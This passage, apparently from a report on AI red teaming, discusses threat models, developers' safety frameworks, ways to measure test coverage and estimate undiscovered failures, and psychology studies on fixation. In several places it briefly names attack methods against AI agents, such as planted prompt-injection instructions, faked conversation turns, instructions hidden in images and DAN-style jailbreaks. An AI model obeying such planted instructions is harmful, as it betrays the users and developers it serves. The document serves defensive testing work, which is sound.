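*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) concerns a different decision, whom to involve. OpenAI works with outside experts to evaluate the capabilities and risks of its models and systems, and presents its process as one that other developers could adapt. The choice of experts partly determines what gets tested, since a virologist and an election lawyer will probably worry about different failures. An organiser can waste this advantage by telling the experts what to look for, as the Chinese government project did when it gave the outside expert it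 had invited a list of words to find.

### The argument for threat models

Microsoft's scenarios are a form of threat model, and Sinha and colleagues argue that every AI red team should use something similar. Their argument borrows from conventional computer security. Before testing, the team should work out which parts of the system are valuable and how likely someone is to attack them. It should profile the probable attackers, including their goals, resources and usual methods, using reports of real attacks and the system's activity records. Then it should rank possible weaknesses by how much harm they could do and how likely someone is to exploit them.

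Organisations favour realistic attacks mainly because they don't have time to test unrealistic ones as well. Sinha and colleagues point to criticism of jailbreak research that extracts information anyone could find with a web search. They also complain that researchers pursue small increases in success rates without asking whether these make any practical difference.

They also want the red team and the system's owner to agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, forbid dangerous actions and settle how the team will report its findings. Such rules already vary widely. Feffer and colleagues found that human testers are frequently told what not to do, and that the time allowed for exercises ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Although a written agreement can narrow a search, it can also protect it. The contractors who were told to let the defenders win might have had a stronger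 case for continuing if their client had agreed in advance which attacks were allowed.

Some people reject this borrowing from computer security. According to Sinha and colleagues, these critics argue that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software, and that forcing AI red teaming into an older structure could hold it back while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it passes through an AI model or a database.

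That is a good answer when there is an attacker, but it is less useful when a chatbot gives a distressed person bad advice, because nobody is trying to exploit anything. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that conventional red teams have mainly considered harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. A team that adopted their methods without adding ordinary users to its threat model would probably inherit this bias.

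Ranking by likelihood also favours threats that have already appeared, because activity records and reports of past attacks contain nothing about attacks that nobody has tried. Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models, especially in research, if they are realistic. But their position paper does not test how a team should divide its time between familiar and speculative threats.

### Which risks developers promise to track

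For the most advanced models, developers make part of this choice in published safety frameworks, their company policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Nine of the 12 companies tracked between two and four areas of risk. The areas were much the same across companies: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Most companies did not explain why they had left other risks out. OpenAI and Meta did publish criteria for including a risk, among them that it should be plausible, severe and measurable. Requiring a risk to be measurable may favour risks for which somebody has already designed a test.

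Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it excluded nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk that a model might copy itself, because it considered research on their likelihood too immature. Another company could treat the same lack of evidence as a reason to investigate.

All 12 policies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for discovering new areas of risk. None gave probability or severity scores for the risks it identified, so an outsider cannot check whether the company's priorities follow from its own estimates. Stelling and colleagues assessed only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice. For instance, they did not count the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in 2022, because it was reported outside the policies. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI,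 had helped write one of the 12 policies, for the Emirati company G42.

### Dividing sixty hours

An invented example shows what a team can lose by misjudging probabilities. A bank has 60 hours to test a chatbot for two equally severe classes of failure, leaking private data (class A) and giving false advice about loans (class B). The chatbot has a class A failure with probability 0.6 and a class B failure with probability 0.3. If a failure exists, *h* hours of testing for it will find it with probability 1 − *e*^(−0.05*h*). The team has an even chance of finding it within about 14 hours, and each further hour adds less to that chance than the one before.

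With *a* hours on class A and *b* on class B, the expected number of failures found is:

0.6(1 − *e*^(−0.05*a*)) + 0.3(1 − *e*^(−0.05*b*)), where *a* + *b* = 60.

The best split makes an extra hour worth the same in either class. If it were worth more in A, the team could gain by moving an hour there from B. Setting the two values equal gives *a* − *b* = ln(0.6/0.3)/0.05, or about 14 hours. The team should therefore spend about 37 hours on A and 23 on B.

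Now suppose a rival bank's chatbot leaks customer data. After hearing the news, the team believes the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, although its own chatbot has not changed. With the same formula, the team would now spend 52 hours on A and 8 on B. The table compares these plans with two simpler ones, using the true probabilities throughout.

| Hours on A | Hours on B | Chance of finding A, if present | Chance of finding B, if present | Expected finds |
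|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 23 | 84% | 68% | 0.71 |
| 30 | 30 | 78% | 78% | 0.70 |
| 52 | 8 | 93% | 33% | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 0.57 |

Reacting to the news reduces the team's expected finds by about 8%, but it halves the chance of catching a failure in class B. If the team finds nothing in B after 8 hours, it is also likely to underestimate the remaining probability of a failure, putting it at about 7% when the correct figure is 22%. Splitting time evenly across the classes does almost as well as the best plan and requires no probability estimates.

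However, if both banks bought their chatbot from the same supplier, news of a leak at one could be a good reason to expect a leak at the other. If 0.9 and 0.1 are the right probabilities, the 52-hour plan yields 0.87 expected finds, while a team that ignored the news and kept to 37 and 23 hours would get only 0.83. Whether the team should change its plan depends on how similar the two systems are, which the team may not be able to tell from a striking headline.

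These numbers rest on the assumptions that both classes are equally easy to search, that the team counts at most one failure in each, and that time spent on one class teaches it nothing about the other. The team in this example also fixes the split in advance, whereas a real team could move to B as soon as it found a leak. The best split would change if the search rates differed or the harms were unequal.

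A smaller budget makes the mistake harder to notice. With only 20 hours, the best plan spends 17 on A and 3 on B and yields 0.39 expected finds. The team that overreacted to the news would spend all 20 on A and still get 0.38, almost as many, without testing class B at all. None of these plans reserves time for a failure class that nobody has listed. A team that wants to look for one must take hours from A and B, and it has no probability estimate to help it decide how many.

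## How to estimate what a red team has missed

A red team could plan its remaining hours better if it knew roughly how much it had missed. It cannot count failures that nobody has found, so it has to estimate them indirectly by counting the categories it has tested, measuring how much its prompts differ, or comparing the failures that separate testers found. All three methods can make a narrow search look nearly complete.

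### Counting categories

The simplest measure is the share of a taxonomy's categories that the team has tested.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a detailed version of this method. Its software attacks AI agents with planted instructions, using a taxonomy that sorts them by how the attacker constructs them into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, an AI attacker writes one instruction for each sub-technique, then reworks the ones that fail. In tests on one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90% of the techniques worked at least once, while no rival attacker exceeded 65%.

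The comparison favours AutoPI because it chose its attacks using the same taxonomy the researchers used to score them. The score also counts only techniques that succeeded, so a team that seriously tried all 34 on a very secure model and failed each time would score zero.

A technique counts as fully covered after a single success, even though the team may have barely explored it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in which the model withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, faking a turn in the conversation. The general attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique.

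Even so, counting distinct vulnerabilities reveals differences that don't show up in a success rate. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, counts combinations of consequence, method and environment, and reports up to 96 of them. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version of ASPIRE that concentrated on exploiting known weaknesses succeeded in 45.5% of its attacks and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

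Combinations are much harder to cover than single categories. Suppose a taxonomy has ten harms, eight techniques and five settings, which makes 400 combinations. Ten well-chosen tests could include every harm, technique and setting at least once while trying only 2.5% of the combinations. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that collections of prompt-injection tests together covered most individual categories but left many combinations untested, and that larger collections did not necessarily cover more.

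If a taxonomy lacks a whole class, as the film company's list might, adding detail to the other classes doesn't help. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* similarly criticizes safety benchmarks for measuring "preexisting notions of harm" when new capabilities can bring new harms.

One partial remedy is to have testers criticise the list while they use it. Kennedy and colleagues describe an October 2024 exercise in which red teamers attacked office software under six risk categories and also assessed how useful the categories were. Testers can report a failure that fits none of the categories, but only if they come across it.

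### Measuring how much prompts differ

A team can also measure variety without a taxonomy. Software can count the words that two prompts share, or turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and measure the distance between the embeddings. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a novelty score based on distance from known prompts and counts how many of six threat categories the attacker activated.

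The trouble is that different words can express the same idea. Take three questions to the film assistant:

- "Which actors left after season three, and why?"
- "Who quit the cast once series three ended?"
- "Which viewers left after season three, and why?"

The questions about actors and the cast are the same attempt to get a spoiler, but they share only one of their 15 different words, an overlap of 7%. The question about viewers belongs to a different failure class because it might expose other people's viewing history, yet it shares seven of nine different words with the question about actors, an overlap of 78%. A score that rewards low word overlap would therefore rank the repeated idea above the new one.

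An embedding would probably do better on this example, but Damianakis and Psounis warn that superficial edits can inflate embedding distances too. They note that Google rewards its automated red teamer for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. This approach still requires someone to decide what counts as a new technique.

Another kind of score measures how evenly a team uses the methods it already knows. *ASPIRE* reports scores of about 0.76 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 means that every successful attack used the same method and 1 means that successful attacks were spread evenly across methods. A high score shows that the attacker isn't relying on one method, but it can't show whether the team has missed other methods.

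These scores may be more useful for following one attacker over time. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the spread of attacks alongside their success rate, because training can narrow what a model produces. Damianakis and Psounis mention that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Developers could detect such narrowing from a falling diversity score, even if the score is a poor measure of coverage.

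### Estimating from overlap

Biologists can estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some deer, mark and release them, then catch another group and count how many are marked. If most of the second group is marked, the population is probably not much larger than the number already caught. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains how software engineers adapted this *capture-recapture* method by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

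The same calculation works for two red teamers. Suppose one finds *n*₁ failures, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* failures appear on both lists. The total number, *N*, is unknown. If the two searches are independent and every failure is equally easy to find, the first tester should have found about the same share of the second tester's list as of all failures:

*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, and therefore *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

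If one tester finds 20 failures and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different failures (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain to be found.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reaches the same formula from a two-by-two table. The two testers found ten failures in common, the first alone found another ten, and the second alone found five. If the searches are independent, the number that neither found should again be 10 × 5 / 10 = 5.

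Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. With 8 failures in common it would be 37.5, and with 12 it would be 25. With none in common, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. Chapman's version corrects for small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. Here it gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5.

The team must first decide which reports describe the same failure. If testers describe one failure in different words and the team counts it as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The team must also choose whether to compare individual failures or failure classes, and to estimate coverage it should compare classes.

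Testers' lists can overlap very little. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that human testers each found between 3 and 13 vulnerabilities in a computer network, for a total of 49 different ones. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others appeared on only one or two testers' lists. This suggests that more vulnerabilities remained. It also shows that some were much easier to find than others, which breaks one of the formula's assumptions.

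### When testers have read the same reports

Now suppose that 60 failures exist, and 30 of them resemble publicised incidents. Both testers have read about those incidents and search only for failures like them. The first finds 20 of the 30 (two thirds), and the second finds 15 (half). If they work independently, they should have about 30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 10 in common.

These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is still 30. The team believes it has found 25 of 30 failures, or 83%, but it has found 25 of 60, or 42%. It has missed five of the failures that resemble the incidents and all 30 of the others. The formula correctly estimated the number of failures in the area both testers searched, but the team mistook this for the total.

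Keeping the testers in separate rooms would not prevent the error, because they read the reports before the test began. Adding a third tester who had read the same reports would not reveal it.

The table shows what the formula would give if the testers searched in other ways. In every case 60 failures exist.

| How the testers search | First finds | Second finds | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
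| Both search for all 60, which are equally easy to find | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Both search only for the 30 that resemble incidents | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Both search for those 30 thoroughly and the rest lightly | 26 | 20 | 11 | 47 |
| Each searches for a different 30, with only 6 in both areas | 20 | 15 | 2 | 150 |

A light search of the neglected area improves the estimate but still leaves it too low. Giving the testers mostly separate areas makes the estimate too high. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors tend to have more defects in common when they collaborate and fewer when they specialise. An organiser who divides up the work may widen the search, but can no longer use this formula to estimate what remains.

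### How well such estimates worked in software inspection

The best evidence on accuracy comes from studies of people who read software documents to find mistakes. Briand and colleagues used eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected the documents individually, and the researchers combined their results to simulate teams of two to six.

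With two inspectors, the simple formula had a median error of −45%, so it would typically have estimated about 16 defects in a document that had 29. The researchers wanted an error of no more than 20% either way, and no method they tried was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. For teams of four or more, they recommended a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Correcting each estimate by the typical error on other documents made some estimates worse.

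The estimates are low partly because some defects are easier to find than others. Both inspectors tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the total look smaller. Shared reading has the same effect, so two red teamers who have read the same reports could underestimate the total for both reasons. Applying this to red teams is an inference from software inspection, since Briand and colleagues did not study AI systems.

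Estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) tested several methods on requirements documents from a university course that contained naturally occurring defects. The estimates tended to be too low after one inspection and too high after a second, so a team cannot assume that the true total is higher than its estimate.

An inaccurate estimate may still help someone decide whether to keep looking. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 sets of conditions and asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's version did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. That is a low standard, since a review they cite found that inspections caught only 57% of defects on average. Inspectors' own judgement may be a better benchmark. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which inspectors guessed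 what share of the defects they had found, with a median error of zero.

Another approach is to plant defects and see how many the inspectors find. A developer might build ten known failures into a test version of a chatbot. If the red team found eight, its chance of detecting a failure would appear to be about 80%. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills in 1972, and report the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Planted failures that imitated famous incidents would probably be even easier to find for a team that had read about those incidents.

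### The chance that the next failure is new

A developer may care more about how often users will encounter the remaining failures than about how many there are. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They use an older statistical method, the *Good-Turing estimate*, which divides the number of defects reported only once by the total number of reports. If users file 200 reports and ten defects appear only once, the estimated chance that the next report will describe a new defect is 10/200, or 5%.

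The reasoning is that if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound, but this holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. The estimate reached or exceeded the true figure in only 53% of runs.

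*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee. Its bound stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. The researchers tried it on 5,001 sessions in which people used AI coding agents. An AI model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 categories.

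They then drew sessions from this collection at random, so they knew the true chance of meeting a new kind of failure, which started at only about 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10%. Using an AI model for most of the labelling reduced the number of sessions that needed a fully reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

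Few human red teams could run thousands of sessions, but a more basic problem is that these methods assume tests are a random sample of how people will use the system, or that the tester knows exactly how the sample differs. Red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. If they keep trying familiar attacks, they will find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. Few kinds will appear only once, so the estimate will be low. It will show how likely the same team is to find something new if it continues in the same way. Li and colleagues can correct for tasks that a tester samples too rarely, but not for tasks the tester never samples.

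The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which is not about red teaming, grouped short pieces of text by the words they shared. Under a strict rule for merging similar pieces, almost every piece counted as a separate kind, and the number of kinds looked unlimited. Under a looser rule, estimates from the same data ranged from about 191 kinds for one task to about 550 for another.

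Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how severe a failure is. A developer could therefore meet the 10% target and still miss a rare failure that does enormous damage.

### What a team needs to record

Many red teams keep only their successes, which is not enough for any of these measures. Here is an invented record of tests on the film assistant:

| Failure class | Hours | Attempts | Successes |
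|---|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | 12 | 140 | 61 |
| Invented facts | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Leaks of viewing history | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsuitable recommendations to children | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A list of successes would show 61 spoilers and make the other three classes look the same. But the team has learned something from its 40 failed attempts to elicit invented facts. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, all 40 would fail only about one time in twenty, so the true success rate for attempts like these is probably below 7%. The team has learned almost nothing from its single attempt to obtain someone's viewing history.

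For each attempt, the team should save the prompt, the model's answer and the verdict, as the software in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) does. It should also record who made the attempt, when, which class of failure they were looking for and which version of the system they tested. Capture-recapture requires a list of everyone who found each failure, including those who found it after a colleague had reported it, and the Good-Turing estimate requires a count of how many times each failure was found. If the team deletes duplicates, it will lose information that both methods need.

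The team should also write down how it defines success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often took their criteria from earlier work without stating them. It also found that judging the same answers for harm in eight different ways changed the success rates and, in one comparison, changed which model appeared safer.

Ambiguous results need their own category. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 20 people who made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes. Of these attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous results count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Because the paper reports all three counts and the session length, readers can calculate both this range and the pace, which averaged between five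 and six attempts per participant per hour.

Hours are a rough measure of effort. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* found no correlation between the time people spent actively typing and their success. But a team that doesn't record its hours can't distinguish a class it spent a week searching from one it tried for an hour.

Finally, each tester should list the incident reports and published attacks they have read, preferably before testing starts. The team can then separate failures that resemble those examples from failures that do not, and estimate how many it missed in each group. Briand and colleagues cite simulations in which grouping defects of similar difficulty improved capture-recapture estimates.

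Suppose the two testers search thoroughly for the 30 failures that resemble past incidents and lightly for the other 30. Among the familiar failures, one finds 20 and the other 15, with 10 in common, which gives an estimate of 30. Among the rest, they find 6 and 5, with 1 in common, which also gives 30. The two estimates add up to the correct total of 60, whereas the combined lists gave 47. The second estimate is fragile, because one more failure in common would halve it to 15. If the testers had searched only for familiar failures, they would have found nothing in the second group, and the formula could not have produced an estimate for it. The team would at least know that its estimate of 30 applied only to failures like those it had read about.

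## What experiments show about known examples and the search for new ones

Asking testers what they have read is useful only if their reading affects what they look for. Researchers have run experiments on related questions since the 1970s. Participants judged why cars fail to start, designed bicycle racks or listed the dangers of working in a nightclub, but none of them tested an AI system.

### A diagram with missing branches

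Engineers draw a *fault tree* to show how something could go wrong. The failure, such as a car that won't start, is at the top, and possible causes, such as a weak battery or too little fuel, branch out beneath it. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree leaves out important branches. They describe the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

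In the main experiment, 93 college students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

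Someone who sees a shortened tree should count the missing causes under "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39 delays to the starting system, the ignition or mischief, and another 7.8 to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47 delays to other problems, but they attributed 14.

| Cause of delay | Full tree (93 students) | No starting system, ignition or mischief (29) | No battery, fuel or other engine problems (26) |
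|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if nothing were lost | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

With the first shortened tree, the students assigned only 16% of the missing delays to "all other problems", which rose by 6.2 when it should have risen by 39. With the second, they assigned 28%. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see, so the number of delays attributed to the battery rose from 26 to 43.

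The researchers did not compare these estimates with records of real breakdowns, so the experiment can't show which group knew most about cars. But all three groups estimated the same thing, and their answers differ too much for all of them to be right. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

The researchers then tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. The second group should have put about 44 delays under "all other problems" but put only 21.5 there. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics put about 41% of the missing delays in that category,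 compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. However, the groups of mechanics were very small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not fully adjust for what was missing.

A harm taxonomy is laid out much like the car diagram, with named categories and sometimes a row for anything else. Suppose a red team divides 60 hours among the rows according to how likely each one seems to contain the next failure. The row for anything else will get about 8 hours instead of 28 if the team misjudges it as badly as the students did with the first shortened tree, and 13 hours instead of 26 if the team does as well as the mechanics.

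One weakness of this comparison is that the students and mechanics were asked to estimate how common problems were, not to find the missing causes. A mechanic who underrates "all other problems" on a form might still check the ignition when working on a real car.

### Why the missing causes seemed unlikely

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of how people arrived at these estimates.

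One was *availability*, or judging something likely because examples come easily to mind. A branch labelled "battery" reminds people of cold mornings and headlights left on. Without an ignition branch, nothing reminds them of worn spark plugs, so they think of fewer ignition faults and assume such faults are rare.

Another explanation was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a worn spark plug but sees no ignition branch may file it under "other engine problems". That person has remembered the cause and only classified it differently.

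The remaining explanation was that people found the diagram credible. They may have assumed that whoever drew it would have included anything important, which would be a sensible reason to give "all other problems" a low number.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the diagram's cover story was. They also watched people come up with causes and, in a separate task, sort causes into branches. They found that availability was a broad threat to the accuracy of such estimates, and that ambiguity reduced accuracy further when the tree's designer could not eliminate it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain, but these expectations explained none of the underestimate.

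Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If credibility were to blame, a manager could tell testers that the list was incomplete, but the 1978 instructions already included a similar warning and it did not help much. Clearer definitions would deal with ambiguity. Availability is harder to correct, because a tester who knows that something is missing still has to think of it.

However, credibility might matter more in a company than it did in a laboratory. A red team's list of harms may come from a regulator or a famous AI developer, and testers have better reasons to trust such a list than a stranger's diagram of a car.

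### Common or merely memorable

Judging by availability often works, since people usually remember common events more easily than rare ones. It misleads them when something else has made an event memorable.

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, were told that motor accidents killed about 50,000 people a year in the United States. They then estimated the annual toll of 40 other causes of death. Participants thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, but diabetes killed about twice as many.

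Combs and Slovic then read two newspapers from opposite coasts, covering alternate months over a year. Together the papers reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. Across all 41 causes, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths in the papers was about 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. After they allowed for how common each cause really was, the correlation was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. They note that this does not prove newspapers mislead readers, because editors may also print what readers already consider important.

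Reports of AI failures probably have the same slant. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a good story, while one that gives slightly wrong advice to thousands of people may never make the news. A tester who judges risks by the reports she remembers would overestimate how often chatbots insult people and underestimate how often they give bad advice.

Memorable events can also affect how bad a failure people imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote Kates, who studied flood-plain residents in the early 1960s. He found that they treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about, and had trouble imagining a flood that had never happened. By analogy, a red team that has read about a chatbot leaking one customer's address may test for leaks without considering that an attacker could obtain the whole database. Kates did not run an experiment, so there could be other explanations.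 For example, residents may have been unable to afford to prepare for larger floods.

The effect of an event may also wear off. Americans bought much more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then steadily less as their memories faded. If testers react the same way, a report they read last week will influence them more than one they read last year.

A risk can become easy to imagine without any incident. In the 1970s, scientists who worked on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) warned of a remote chance that newly created organisms would cause contamination. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people forgot that the danger was hypothetical. The scientists soon regretted raising the subject. This effect could help a red team, since listing a hypothetical failure might be enough to get somebody to test for it.

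### How remembering some things gets in the way of others

Availability explains why people overestimate what they can easily recall. Memory researchers have found a related effect called *part-list cuing*. People study a list of words, and the experimenter later shows them some of the words to help them remember the others. They often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who got no help.

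One explanation is that people keep thinking of the words they have just seen until they give up. In an invented example, a tester knows ten kinds of failure, each equally likely to come to mind. She then reads incident reports about three of them, and each of those three becomes five times as likely to come to mind as any of the others. The chance that her next idea is one of the other seven falls from 70% to 7/(7 + 3 × 5), or about 32%.

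Suppose she stops when three ideas in a row belong to the three kinds she has read about. Before she read the reports, the chance that she would stop without any idea from the other seven kinds was 0.3³, or about 3%. Afterwards it is (15/22)³, or about 32%. She still remembers the other seven kinds and would probably get to some of them if she kept going.

This model leaves out the main benefit of incident reports: they tell people things they didn't know. If one of the three reports describes a kind of failure she has never heard of, she now knows 11 kinds instead of ten. A beginner who knows only a few kinds of failure can learn a lot from the reports and has few others in memory for them to block. Someone who already knows most of the cases may learn nothing new and still find it harder to think of anything else. Part-list cuing experiments also test how well people recall words they have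 studied, so they are a better guide to how testers recall old attacks than to how they invent new ones.

### Designers who copy the drawing

Design researchers study a similar problem called *fixation*, in which people produce ideas that stay close to an example they have just seen. The term comes from Jansson and Smith, who in 1991 described it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. According to *Where next for fixation* (2017), the concept grew out of older psychology research showing that people have trouble seeing other uses for an object when they know its normal use, and that they can get stuck in one way of solving a problem.

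Jansson and Smith asked engineering students and practising mechanical engineers to come up with as many designs as possible for items such as a bicycle rack for a car and a measuring cup for blind people. Half first saw a drawing of a possible design, while the others received only the written problem. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports the main result, which is that people who had seen the drawing reused its features unusually often on four different design problems.

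Some participants may have kept close to the drawing because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. *Design fixation*, another paper on the effect, reports that the experimenters presented the drawing as a guide to the format they wanted. A manager's list of topics gives testers a similar hint, but an incident report doesn't, because nobody expects a tester to submit the same failure again. The experiment may therefore be more relevant to testers who work from such lists than to those who read incident reports.

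Incident reports also differ from these examples in that most are text, sometimes with a screenshot. *Idea fixation in design* points out that the early studies mainly used pictures to cause fixation. Purcell and Gero's 1996 experiment included both pictures and written instructions, but they did not explicitly discuss whether the two had different effects. A written account leaves more to the reader's imagination, which might make it easier to depart from.

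It also seems possible to reduce fixation. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) found that teams of master's students copied less from examples after learning about the effect.

### Fewer kinds of idea, but more unusual ones

Whether examples help depends on what researchers measure. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2017) list the number, quality, novelty and variety of ideas among the measures used, and note that number is the most common. The table applies these measures to an invented tester attacking the film assistant.

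| Measure | Meaning | The tester's result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many ideas there are | She proposes 12 attacks |
| Variety | How many different kinds of idea there are | All 12 are ways to get spoilers |
| Novelty | How unusual the ideas are | Nobody else thought of asking about actors' contracts |
| Quality | How well the ideas work | Nine of the 12 attacks produce a spoiler |

She does well on three of the four measures, but she has tested only one kind of failure. Of the four, variety comes closest to measuring coverage, provided it counts kinds of failure.

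In *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories but were more novel. The more people copied, the better the quality of their ideas. Examples improved novelty and quality more when there were fewer of them and when they were less common, and a single uncommon example worked best.

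Sio and colleagues suggest that people can produce fewer kinds of idea but more unusual ones because an uncommon example leads them to stop moving between different parts of a problem and search one remote part thoroughly. A tester who reads that a chatbot followed instructions hidden in a photograph might spend the afternoon hiding instructions in menus, maps and children's drawings. Some of these attacks could be new, but meanwhile she would not be checking whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

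The result for quality may depend on the examples, since copying decent designs would produce decent designs. Red teamers could likewise get good results by copying an attack that still works, but probably not by copying one the developer has already blocked. In Yu and colleagues' study, self-described experts mostly imitated known jailbreaks and tended to get better results than novices did.

How much a red team covers also depends on whether its members have all seen the same example. For example, five testers who haven't read any incident reports might all think of the same six failure classes, so the team covers six. If all five read the same report and narrow down to the same three classes, the team covers three. If each reads a different report and considers three classes, one that everyone considers and two that no one else does, the team covers 11. In that last case, each tester considers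 fewer classes but the team covers more. These numbers are made up to illustrate that possibility, and real testers might not spread out so neatly.

The choice of example could matter too. In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) noted that examples did not always cause fixation and could stimulate creativity. They proposed that some examples restrict people's ideas while others stimulate them. For a red team, a report about a failure in an unfamiliar kind of product might suggest a whole class of attacks, while another version of the DAN jailbreak probably would not.

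### Listing hazards at work

Designing a bicycle rack is quite different from looking for ways a system could fail. Workplace risk assessment is closer, because the task is to list everything that could go wrong.

In *Anchor-based Goals and Personality Effects on Hazard Identification in Risk Assessment* (Fleming and England, 2020), 72 British undergraduates read descriptions of four jobs (mechanic, hairdresser, nightclub security guard and newsagent) and listed the hazards they could find in each. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the students that experts usually find at least two hazards, and told the other half that experts usually find at least eight. Two raters, who did not know which number each student had seen, compared the answers with a list of 46 valid hazards and added any valid ones they had missed.

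Students who saw the number two found 11.0 of the 46 hazards on average, or 24%. Those who saw the number eight found 15.5, or 34%. The difference was statistically significant for every job except the mechanic's. Students with the higher target also wrote more, but this did not fully explain the result. No student found every hazard in any of the four jobs, and only one found more than eight in a single job.

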